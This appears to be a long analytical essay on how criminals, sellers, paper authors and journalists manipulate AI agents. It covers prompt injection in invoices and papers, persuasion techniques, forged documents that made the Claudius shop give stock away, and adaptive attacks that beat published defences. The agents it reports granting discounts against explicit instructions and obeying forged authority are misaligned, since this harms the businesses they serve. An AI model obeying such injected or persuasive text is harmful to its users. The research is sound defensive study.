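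*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Sublime Security saw on 22 October 2026, aimed at both people and AI agents. The emails carried fake invoices for about $88,000, along with invented earlier correspondence, and used the names of the target company's founders or chief executive. They offered a 10% discount that would soon expire, to hurry the reader. Most went to financial controllers, who typically supervise a company's accounts and payments. The emails also contained hidden instructions for any AI agent that summarised the controller's messages or acted on them.

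Adding the hidden text costs a criminal very little, since the fake invoice has to be written anyway. If $150 of software raised the chance of a single $88,000 payment by 0.2 percentage points, it would more than pay for itself, leaving aside the risk of prison. The choice of victims also resembles the cases of human officials, because the senders wrote to people who could approve a large payment and also tried to influence the software around them. An agent that only summarises email cannot make payments, but it might affect what the controller notices, much as an adviser affects what a ruler hears.

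Sublime saw only messages, so the campaign is evidence of attempted fraud, not successful theft. The evidence that agents have actually lost money to criminals is weaker. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes unauthorised payments and financial losses to two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler. But an AI system wrote the entry's summary, and it could easily misreport an attempt as a loss. Until a victim, a bank or Zscaler confirms the payments, it is safer to treat these campaigns as attempts too.

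The small number of confirmed thefts doesn't show that agents resist criminals well, because it could have other causes. Perhaps few agents can yet pay large sums without a person's approval, or criminals have hardly tried. Some thefts may also go unconfirmed, because victims have reasons to keep quiet and a payment that an agent made under a criminal's influence may look like any other fraud in a bank's records.

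### The banks' warning

In September 2026, a group of banks including NatWest and Bank of America warned that AI shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and breaches of privacy (Tuoi Tre News, *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026). The group had six members, according to Ofonagoro's *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (2026). These agents choose products for their users and may also pay for them, so every seller can gain by influencing them, and fake shops can gain the most.

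*美银等多家银行警告* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, gives more of the banks' reasoning. An agent may ask for a customer's card details and type them directly into a shopping site, or steer the customer towards a way of paying that offers less protection. The banks say that customers are keen to use these agents but do not know whether the agents act in their interest, or who would help them after a mistake or a fraud. They add that the technology is developing faster than industry standards and consumer protection.

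The warning is a forecast and contains no count of thefts. The banks also have a commercial interest, because shopping agents that move customers away from cards take business from card issuers. The warning may still be right, since banks often have to refund customers after a fraud and so have good reason to look for new kinds early. Use of AI in shopping is also rising quickly from a low base. The British department store John Lewis said in September that AI agents accounted for 2.5% of its searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

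Among other measures, the banks want sellers and payment companies to know when an agent has taken part in a purchase. This would help show how well agents resist fraud in practice, because banks could compare the fraud rate for agents' payments with the rate for similar payments that people made themselves.

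## An AI shopkeeper among friendly staff and determined journalists

Customers have reason to influence an AI agent that runs a shop, just as sellers have reason to influence one that shops. Unlike Freysa, an agent that runs a shop or pays invoices can't refuse everybody. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, had an agent run a shop in a trial called Project Vend.

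### A month in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the company's models, ran a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

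Staff found that they could get lower prices by asking. Claudius handed out numerous discount codes and let many other customers use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal that had become popular in the office. It also offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days.

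Some of the losses had little to do with pressure. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes to sell at a loss, having quoted prices without any research. It also passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, so it resisted plainly dangerous requests better than those that were only bad for business.

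Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. An assistant is meant to serve whoever is talking to it, whereas a shopkeeper's interests partly conflict with the customer's.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found the same weakness across the company's seven machines, which were in the offices of AI and related companies and had been run with six different models. The report describes all of the agents as "very sycophantic", meaning too eager to please. They gave discounts against explicit instructions, and none made a meaningful profit. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Reminding an agent of its profit goal helped, whether the reminder came from Andon Labs or a well-meaning customer.

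The machines had sold about $14,000 of goods to some 500 people, an average of $28 each. Yet on most days, people at each site made several attempts to fool or jailbreak the agent. Trying was free and carried no penalty, and many were probably after amusement more than cheap snacks, so the money at stake in such a setting is a poor guide to how much pressure the agent will face.

### Better tools and an AI manager

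A second *Project Vend* report (Anthropic, 2025) covers the following months. Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gave the agent software for tracking customers, a constant view of what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It did not add special defences against manipulation.

The shop's finances improved, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared even as it expanded to New York and London. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedure. Claudius now had to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request, which generally led to higher prices and longer waits.

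Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's manager. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the business money. It refused over a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour's management.

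The profits are an imperfect measure of resistance because the pressure changed too. Staff had begun to tire of haggling, and some had moved on to other tricks. One claimed, without evidence, to speak for a large group of voters in a poll to name the manager, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee had been elected chief executive. The people running the trial had to step in and restore Seymour, and such interventions make the shop look more resistant to pressure than it was.

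### Three weeks at the Wall Street Journal

After the novelty had worn off at its own offices, Anthropic invited Wall Street Journal reporters to attack both versions of the shop. The trial began in mid-November 2025 and lasted three weeks. Joanna Stern, who hosted it, describes it in an article that the Greek news site To Vima republished. According to Wilkins, in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, Claudius started with $1,000. People approved its orders at first, and later it could spend up to $80 per order without approval.

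The first version of Claudius, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, was strict while only a handful of people could talk to it. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages trying to convince it of a false story about its origins and identity, until it announced that everything would be free for a short period. A colleague then made a false claim about company rules, and Claudius cut all prices to zero. It also approved a PlayStation 5, a live fish and wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

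After a week, Anthropic switched to the second version, which used Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour as manager. It turned down price cuts and special requests for a while. Then the reporter who had sent the 140 messages forged company documents in which a board suspended Seymour's authority and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, which eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

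| Setting | Model | AI manager | Customers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, phase one | Sonnet 3.7 | No | Staff | Lost money through discounts and underpricing |
| Anthropic, phase two | Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Yes | Staff, increasingly tired of haggling | Few loss-making weeks |
| Newsroom, first version | Sonnet 3.7 | No | Nearly 70 journalists | Everything free within about a week |
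| Newsroom, second version | Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | The same journalists | Firm for a while, then everything free |

The difference between the first and second rows is weak evidence about the newer models alone, because the tools, the manager and the customers' enthusiasm also changed. The second and fourth rows are more alike. Much the same design made money among Anthropic's staff but gave away its stock within two weeks in the newsroom. The journalists may have been better at persuasion, they had a story to gain if they succeeded, and they had practised on the first version. Also, the organisers at Anthropic had intervened when things went wrong, while nobody at the newspaper was trying to keep the shop solvent. One trial of each version is not enough to separate these causes or estimate a failure rate.

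Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius may have unravelled because its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, had filled up. As conversations accumulated, the agent could more easily lose track of its goals. This fits the slow collapse over 140 messages, where each message became part of what the model read before answering the next. It less obviously explains why a single false rule worked.

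Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that designed the trial, added that the model had fewer guardrails than the version of Claude ordinary users get. That may explain why Claudius offered to buy stun guns and cigarettes for the journalists. It's less clear that the usual guardrails would have stopped the giveaways, because asking for free chips isn't harmful.

### Why the manager gave little protection

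A second reviewer helps only if they make different mistakes from the first. Suppose a clerk would grant 20% of improper requests, but must first clear each one with a manager who also errs 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, only 4% of improper requests get through. If both fall for the same requests, 20% get through, as many as without the manager.

Seymour was close to the second case. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions months ahead, both agents were ready to sign, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Seymour approved about eight in nine requests for leniency. Some of those requests were presumably reasonable, but the approval rate does not suggest much independence.

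The forged documents also reached Seymour through Claudius. A manager who relies on a subordinate's account inherits the subordinate's false beliefs, and may trust them more because they come from a colleague. Andon Labs also found that in long conversations the two agents tended to drive each other towards ever grander language. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the pair had spent the night discussing "eternal transcendence". A manager that drifts along with its subordinate can't give the sober reminders about profit that worked when people gave them.

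Checks outside the agents worked better. At one of Andon Labs' sites, people posing as one of its employees persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but they got nothing because a person had to approve the final purchase. The newsroom's $80 limit was weaker because thirteen $80 orders would use up the whole $1,000, and the limit applied to what Claudius spent, not what it charged. Checkout software that refused any price below cost would have stopped the goods from being given away, whatever the two agents had come to accept.

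### Testing persuasion with a control group

The shop trials had no control group, so they can't show how much any kind of appeal contributed. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such appeals on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that was already old at the time. They asked it to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug, both of which it was supposed to refuse. Some versions of each request used one of seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, and closely matched versions did not. To test flattery, for example, they praised the model in one version and human beings in the other.

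Across 28,000 conversations, the principles raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025) reports increases from 28.1% to 67.4% for insults and from 38.5% to 76.5% for drugs. The evidence is narrower than the number of conversations suggests, because seven principles and two requests make only 14 pairs of prompts. Running each prompt 1,000 times measures the effect of that wording very precisely, but it doesn't show how another wording would do.

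*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger experiment, with 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. These models are newer and reason before they answer, but they are still among their makers' smaller models. All the requests concerned regulated drugs and related chemicals. The models complied in 35.3% of conversations without a persuasion principle and 51.3% with one. The table shows both rates for each principle.

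| Principle | Insult request, 2025 | Drug requests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liking (praise) | 28% to 50% | 19% to 26% |
| Reciprocity (a favour first) | 12% to 23% | 24% to 31% |
| Authority | 32% to 72% | 25% to 35% |
| Scarcity (little time left) | 13% to 85% | 54% to 63% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 90% to 96% | 57% to 76% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 2% to 47% | 23% to 45% |
| Commitment (a smaller request first) | 19% to 100% | 47% to 83% |

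Ingratiation corresponds to the first two rows, which show the smallest effects in 2026. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". Flattery still worked a little, much as it does on chief executives. But Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a ranking, because the effects depended heavily on the wording.

Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller overall effect partly to the newer models' reasoning and partly to the earlier experiment's use of an easy request, the insult. The second explanation can't account for much, because the 2025 drug request on its own produced a rise of 38 points. The newer models do seem harder to persuade. The overall compliance rates are less informative, because the researchers picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

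Both experiments show that ordinary social appeals affect language models, which the newsroom trial could only suggest. Because they used short, scripted exchanges, they do not measure what someone can achieve by trying for hours and adapting to each refusal, as the reporter did with Claudius.

### AI-run shops in 2026

Andon Labs has since given its agents more to control. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique where an agent called Luna chooses the products and prices (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). In Stockholm, another agent, Mona, has a lease, a budget and full operating authority over a café (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, 2026). The machine at Anthropic's headquarters was still running this year, and OpenAI and xAI have their own machines (Sources, *What happens when AI runs a store*).

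Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg (2026) in June that he doubted people could run the Anthropic machine much better. Lichtenberg's article, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, also describes a new test in which about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to break Vendo, an agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery, whereas forged documents had brought down the newsroom shop.

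That is encouraging, but the two forgeries are hard to compare. The Fortune letter seems to have supported a request for forbidden goods, which even the first Claudius usually refused in Anthropic's office, while the earlier documents were used to ask for free snacks. Even well-meaning people at Fortune could cause trouble, because dozens of simultaneous requests were enough to make Vendo lose track of orders and record purchases it hadn't made.

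In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report by the local news site SFGate that found no customers and mounting losses at Andon Market. The shop may be badly run, but its losses aren't evidence that anyone has manipulated it.

Luna's authority over its staff matters more to the people affected than a discount would. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna decided in August to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting the lateness policy it had written. Andon Labs formally employs the staff, and *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. A worker who wanted to keep the job by flattering or deceiving Luna would therefore have had to convince those people too.

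## Messages aimed at AI systems that review papers and recommend products

Andon Labs deliberately gave Luna authority over a shop, but an AI system can also gain influence that nobody intended. Scientific conferences and journals rely on peer review, in which other researchers read a paper and recommend accepting or rejecting it. When a reviewer has a chatbot write the review, the chatbot influences the decision, even if the conference forbids using one. By 2025, some authors were including messages to these chatbots in their papers.

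### Hidden requests for praise

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 preprints, papers posted online before peer review, contained instructions telling AI tools to praise them. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Peking University, South Korea's KAIST and Columbia University, and most of the papers were in computer science. White text or tiny type hid the instructions from human readers. These were indirect prompt injections, because an author has no right to instruct a reviewer's software.

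Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers on the same preprint site. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, two to do both, and three to follow an outline listing great strengths and trivial weaknesses. Much of the wording was identical, so authors had probably copied it from one another. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites, but treats 18 as a minimum because an author could include the text in the version sent to reviewers and leave it out of the public one.

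Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science's *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces the idea of injecting text into papers to sway AI reviewers to a November 2024 social media post and a December 2024 research paper, both meant to expose the weakness. The effect depends on how the reviewer uses AI. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own tests it changed nothing when the reviewer had explicitly asked for criticism.

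The authors disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. A KAIST professor told Nikkei that the hidden text was inappropriate and that the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A professor at Japan's Waseda University defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI against the rules. Another author, interviewed for the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), compared hiding the text to putting hot sauce in one's lunch to catch a colleague who steals it. One of this author's earlier papers had been rejected after what looked like an AI-written review, although the other two reviewers leaned towards acceptance.

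The grievance may be fair, but the comparison fails because hot sauce punishes the thief, whereas a hidden request for praise rewards the author at the expense of others competing for a place. Lin points out that a real trap would expose the use of AI without helping the author. The interviewed author objected that a reviewer would notice an obvious trap and could then get around it. A discreet trap, such as an instruction to cite a made-up paper, would avoid that problem.

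ICML's organisers also rejected the defence, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. They argued that an author who tries to bribe a reviewer commits misconduct even though the reviewer is not supposed to take bribes. The comparison is sound as a judgement of the author, but it fits the reviewer less well. A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot may never learn that the text was there, and so may have no chance to refuse it as they could refuse a bribe.

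Penalties have since increased. The author who spoke to the blog lost a paper for misconduct under rules that had not explicitly mentioned hidden prompts. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* now forbids them, and the conference may reject all of an author's submissions if one contains a hidden prompt, even when some co-authors did not know about it. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) treats hidden prompts as research misconduct.

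### Catching reviewers who used AI

A hidden request is worth making only if an AI system is likely to read it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, which allowed reviewers to write with AI. Detection software had labelled 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. At least 8,015 of the 19,490 papers, or 41%, had received one or more of these.

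Bans on AI did not remove the incentive to plant such messages either, because some reviewers ignored the bans. ICML 2026 assigned each reviewer to either a complete ban on AI or a policy that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to accept the ban. The organisers then hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling any AI system to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by accident. A person also checked every match. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by the organisers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), gives the results.

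| What ICML counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviews that broke the ban | 795 (about 1% of all reviews) |
| Reviewers who wrote them | 506 |
| Of these, reviewers whose own submissions ICML rejected | 398 |
| Papers rejected | 497 (about 2% of submissions) |
| Reviewers removed because over half their reviews broke the ban | 51 |

The rejected papers were the offenders' own submissions, not the papers they had reviewed. Each of the 398 was the designated "reciprocal reviewer" for at least one submission, and so owed the conference reviews in return for having it considered. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

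The 1% understates how often reviewers broke the ban, because it is a share of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed some use of AI. The trap also missed anyone who noticed the instruction or rewrote the chatbot's answer, and it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. This is indirect evidence that authors' hidden requests could work too, although a model may be more likely to insert a harmless phrase than to change its verdict.

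The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that a second machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, drew complaints after setting a similar trap in 2026. The computer scientist Sören Auer said that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Auer had at first rejected a paper, believing that its authors had planted the hidden instruction, and withdrew the objection only after finding the same instruction in a second paper. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, called the traps a poor mechanism that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved.

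Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replied that it was workable and had received "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of pasted AI reviews. The NeurIPS organisers said they tell any reviewer who reports the hidden text not to penalise the paper. This helps only if the reviewer reports it. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at one in 10,000, but that figure covers innocent reviewers, whereas Auer's mistake nearly harmed innocent authors. The complaint about trust is weaker, because ICML offered reviewers nothing and only recorded what they had already chosen to do, while Abscam's agents tempted politicians with money.

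### Rewriting papers for AI reviewers

An author can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. Baumann and colleagues took 60 random papers from ICLR 2026 and had a language model rewrite each one, with no new experiments and no person checking the result. They tested 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. On average, the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on a scale of 1 to 10. Rewriting a paper cost about $0.25.

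Most of the changes were stylistic. The new versions more often used cautious words such as "may" and "suggests", and emphatic ones such as "strong" and "robust". But the experiment did not test style alone, because the rewriting model had seen the AI reviewer's first review, one of the four sets of instructions told it to jailbreak the reviewer, and some rewrites added interpretations that the results did not support. *Style over Substance?* (2026) isolates style more strictly by changing one feature of the language at a time and having the AI reviewer score each version separately. The effects stayed in the same direction when the reviewer's instructions changed.

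A rise of 0.45 points would not matter for most papers, but could for those near the acceptance threshold. In *Review Arcade* (2026), superficial automated edits raised the overall AI score of 36% of papers. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) finds that low initial scores are the easiest to raise, whether by rephrasing the paper or exaggerating its claims. This may be partly chance, since a paper that an erratic reviewer scored unusually low will tend to score higher the second time even without edits.

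This kind of rewriting resembles lobbying, because it openly tries to present a case well and breaks no obvious rule. ICML allows authors to use AI in their writing, and an author could truthfully acknowledge it. Making the tone more confident would not be misconduct unless the rewrite also invented support for a result.

Baumann and colleagues argue that AI reviewers are more exposed to this influence than people are. A single rewriting method raised scores from all three AI models, whereas a style that impresses one human reviewer may annoy the next. If every author used the method, nobody would gain much over the others, as when rivals' spending cancels out in Tullock's contest, but papers would become more alike. In the experiment, the average similarity between papers' opening sections rose by 6.5%.

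### Companies that write for AI assistants

Sellers have a similar reason to write for the AI assistants that people consult before buying. Microsoft (2026) looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different instructions, from 31 companies, meant to bias the assistants' later advice. Many were behind buttons offering to summarise a web page. Clicking one sent the assistant a request that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. The instruction arrived as though the user had typed it, and could affect answers weeks later.

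All 31 companies were real businesses, including one that sold security products. Their instructions named the company or website to be favoured, whereas criminals who use prompt injection to steal money hide who they are. The companies presumably expected little punishment, and ready-made tools meant the technique took almost no effort. Microsoft gives no success rate, but says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier no longer occurred.

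Other companies pay vendors to publish web pages that AI assistants will find, cite and repeat, a service the vendors call generative engine optimisation. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) bought two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese vendor and used the accounts that published them to trace a larger network. They attribute 466,357 promotional articles on three platforms to 1,985 accounts. Only the two articles they bought were certainly paid for, and they inferred the rest from signs such as copied titles and several accounts promoting the same brand within a day.

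The articles seem to be written mainly for machines. The typical account on Bilibili, one of the platforms, had nine followers. Yet when Tang and colleagues put shopping questions to nine Chinese and American assistants, accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the retrievable pages the assistants cited. Counting every page that names a client, including some genuine coverage, raises the share to 20%. One client, a bicycle maker, was the subject of 1,185 articles, many of which put it at the top of a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Baidu's assistant repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers.

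The benefit to clients is less clear. In a test of 14 of them, assistants named the client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in 68%, but some clients might have done as well without the articles. Clients with more articles were not named more often. If extra articles achieve nothing, a well-informed client would stop buying them, but clients may have no better evidence than the vendors' advertisements.

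### What sways a shopping agent

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) used controlled experiments to isolate the effect of a single sentence on AI models' product choices. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase measures what the sentence is worth to the seller. The study ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines. The table gives three of the models' results for headphones.

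| Sentence in the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

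With GPT-4o, an older model, the claim of 10,000 customers was worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. Success rates alone would have hidden much of this variation. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with few left in stock 95% of the time, but a 1.6% price difference cancelled the advantage. The figures also depend on each model's sensitivity to price. Claude Sonnet usually chose the experts' choice when prices were equal, but a small price increase was enough to make it switch. Each category had only six pairs of products, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences between sentences.

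In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic mock shop with eight products on a page. They gave a second AI agent data on competitors' sales and let it rewrite one product's description. A single rewrite clearly raised the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. Position on the page also affected purchases, even when the model was instructed to ignore it. An update to one of Google's models switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller's advantage may not last.

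More aggressive text can have a larger effect. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Nestaas and colleagues in which manipulative pages led commercial assistants to recommend a fictitious camera 59.4% of the time, up from 34.0%. Those assistants have changed since then.

### Presentation and manipulation

Buecheler and colleagues separate legitimate persuasion from manipulation by whether the claim is true. Under their rule, a seller may mention 10,000 customers if they exist, and doing so gives the buyer some real information. A false claim is manipulation even if it is displayed openly. The rule is sensible but doesn't account for the effect of wording. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" state the same fact, but GPT-4o accepted a price 22% higher when given the first.

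Even if every sentence in a paid article were accurate, readers would still want to know that the top-ranked brand had paid for the ranking. For this reason, China's Advertising Law requires advertising to be identifiable. American candidates must likewise report campaign donations, but an AI assistant's list of sources may not show that a seller paid for some of them.

The shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose products with an endorsement. Sellers may therefore lose sales by labelling their advertisements and gain sales by disguising them as independent advice.

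Requiring messages to be true and disclosed would rule out most of the worst cases, including the planted memories and the hidden requests for praise, which conceal an author's instruction from the person who relies on the AI. Favourable wording of a true fact would meet both requirements. Forbidding sellers from describing a 90% satisfaction rate in the way that suits them would be unreasonable, so the remedy has to be a model that treats favourable and unfavourable wordings of the same fact alike, as Llama 3.3 70B already did.

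### Whether the pressure grew with the audience

A seller's gain from influencing an assistant should grow with the number of people who take its advice. Suppose a rewritten description raises a seller's share of purchases by four percentage points and each sale earns $10. The rewrite costs the same to write however many people use the assistant, but it is worth $400 if 1,000 people shop through it and $400,000 if a million do.

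The Chinese network provides the best evidence that effort grew. On the Bilibili accounts that Tang and colleagues followed most closely, promotional articles increased 2.8-fold from 2024 to 2025, mostly because the number of active accounts rose from 349 to 850. Over the same period, while Chinese assistants were adding web search, articles that rank products or tell buyers which to choose rose from 16% to 57% of the total. Assistants can easily turn such articles into recommendations.

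These figures cannot show whether effort rose in proportion to the audience. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by mid-2026, but Tang and colleagues give no matching figure for 2024. Their count may exaggerate the growth because it leaves out accounts that closed before the study. Some of the articles were probably aimed at ordinary search engines as well. The number of articles also doesn't measure spending, since AI has made articles much cheaper to write.

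Publicity changed the form of the pressure more than its amount. In March 2026 a national television programme showed a vendor getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. The share of the network's Bilibili articles with explicit rankings in their titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% by September, but the number of accounts publishing each month did not fall after the broadcast. Tang and colleagues cannot tell whether the vendors were avoiding regulators or their clients wanted something different.

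The records are less extensive elsewhere. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025. Microsoft's count of 31 companies covers a single 60-day period, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Google searched a large archive of public web pages, excluding social media, for prompt injections. The malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, but most of what Google found looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners.

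Conferences probably already have the missing data for peer review, since they hold the versions of papers that authors sent to reviewers. They could search several years of these for hidden requests, as the statistics blog that traced the idea's origin has asked ICML and NeurIPS to do. Comparing the yearly counts with the share of reviews written by AI would show whether authors hid requests more often as AI reviewers became more common, at least until the penalties increased.

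## AI defences that passed fixed tests and then met adaptive attackers

Developers of defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection usually report results on a fixed test, and those results are often excellent. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had stopped almost every attack in their original tests. When they adapted their attacks to the defences, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

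The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and can pay for plenty of computing, because a defence that fails after a day of computing on rented machines offers little security against anyone with money at stake.

### Twelve defences tested again

Many of the experiments used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office jobs in which an AI agent comes across an injected instruction while working for a user. Nasr and colleagues chose 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The fixed test used one standard attack on each. The adaptive attack used a language model to revise each attempt based on the agent's responses, with up to 800 tries per combination. The table shows the share of combinations on which an attack worked, for two models that were current at the time.

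| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed test | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed test | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

Spotlighting marks the text so the model can distinguish trusted parts from untrusted ones. PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate models that screen text for attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions the agent takes both times, which an injected instruction probably caused.

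GPT-5 Mini scored 0% on the fixed test with or without a defence, so the test gave a company no basis for choosing a defence for that model. Adaptive attacks showed that some defences helped and others hardly did. PIGuard protected Gemini best, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, which few owners would accept.

Training a model on known attacks did not solve the problem either. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, failed against 2% of attacks on the fixed test and 96% of adaptive ones. Keeping the MELON defence secret helped a little. With Llama 3.3 70B, attackers who knew nothing about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases, and those who knew exactly how it worked succeeded in 95%.

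Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, which drew more than 500 people. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, defence and model that both people and the program attacked, while the program succeeded on 69%. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The group's success on every combination therefore came from the number and variety of people as well as from individual skill, which suggests that a decision is in more danger from many attackers than from a single good one.

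### More tries and better tries

An adaptive attacker learns from failure and also gets far more tries than a fixed test allows, so comparing the two kinds of test doesn't separate these effects. In most of the cases in the table, the first success typically came within 60 tries, so even a modest number of extra attempts mattered.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment that separates the effect of revising an attack from the effect of making more tries. An attacking model had a fixed number of tries against another model. In one version the tries were independent, and in the other the attacker could see what had happened so far and revise. The attacker succeeded on more test cases when it could revise, and its advantage grew with the number of tries.

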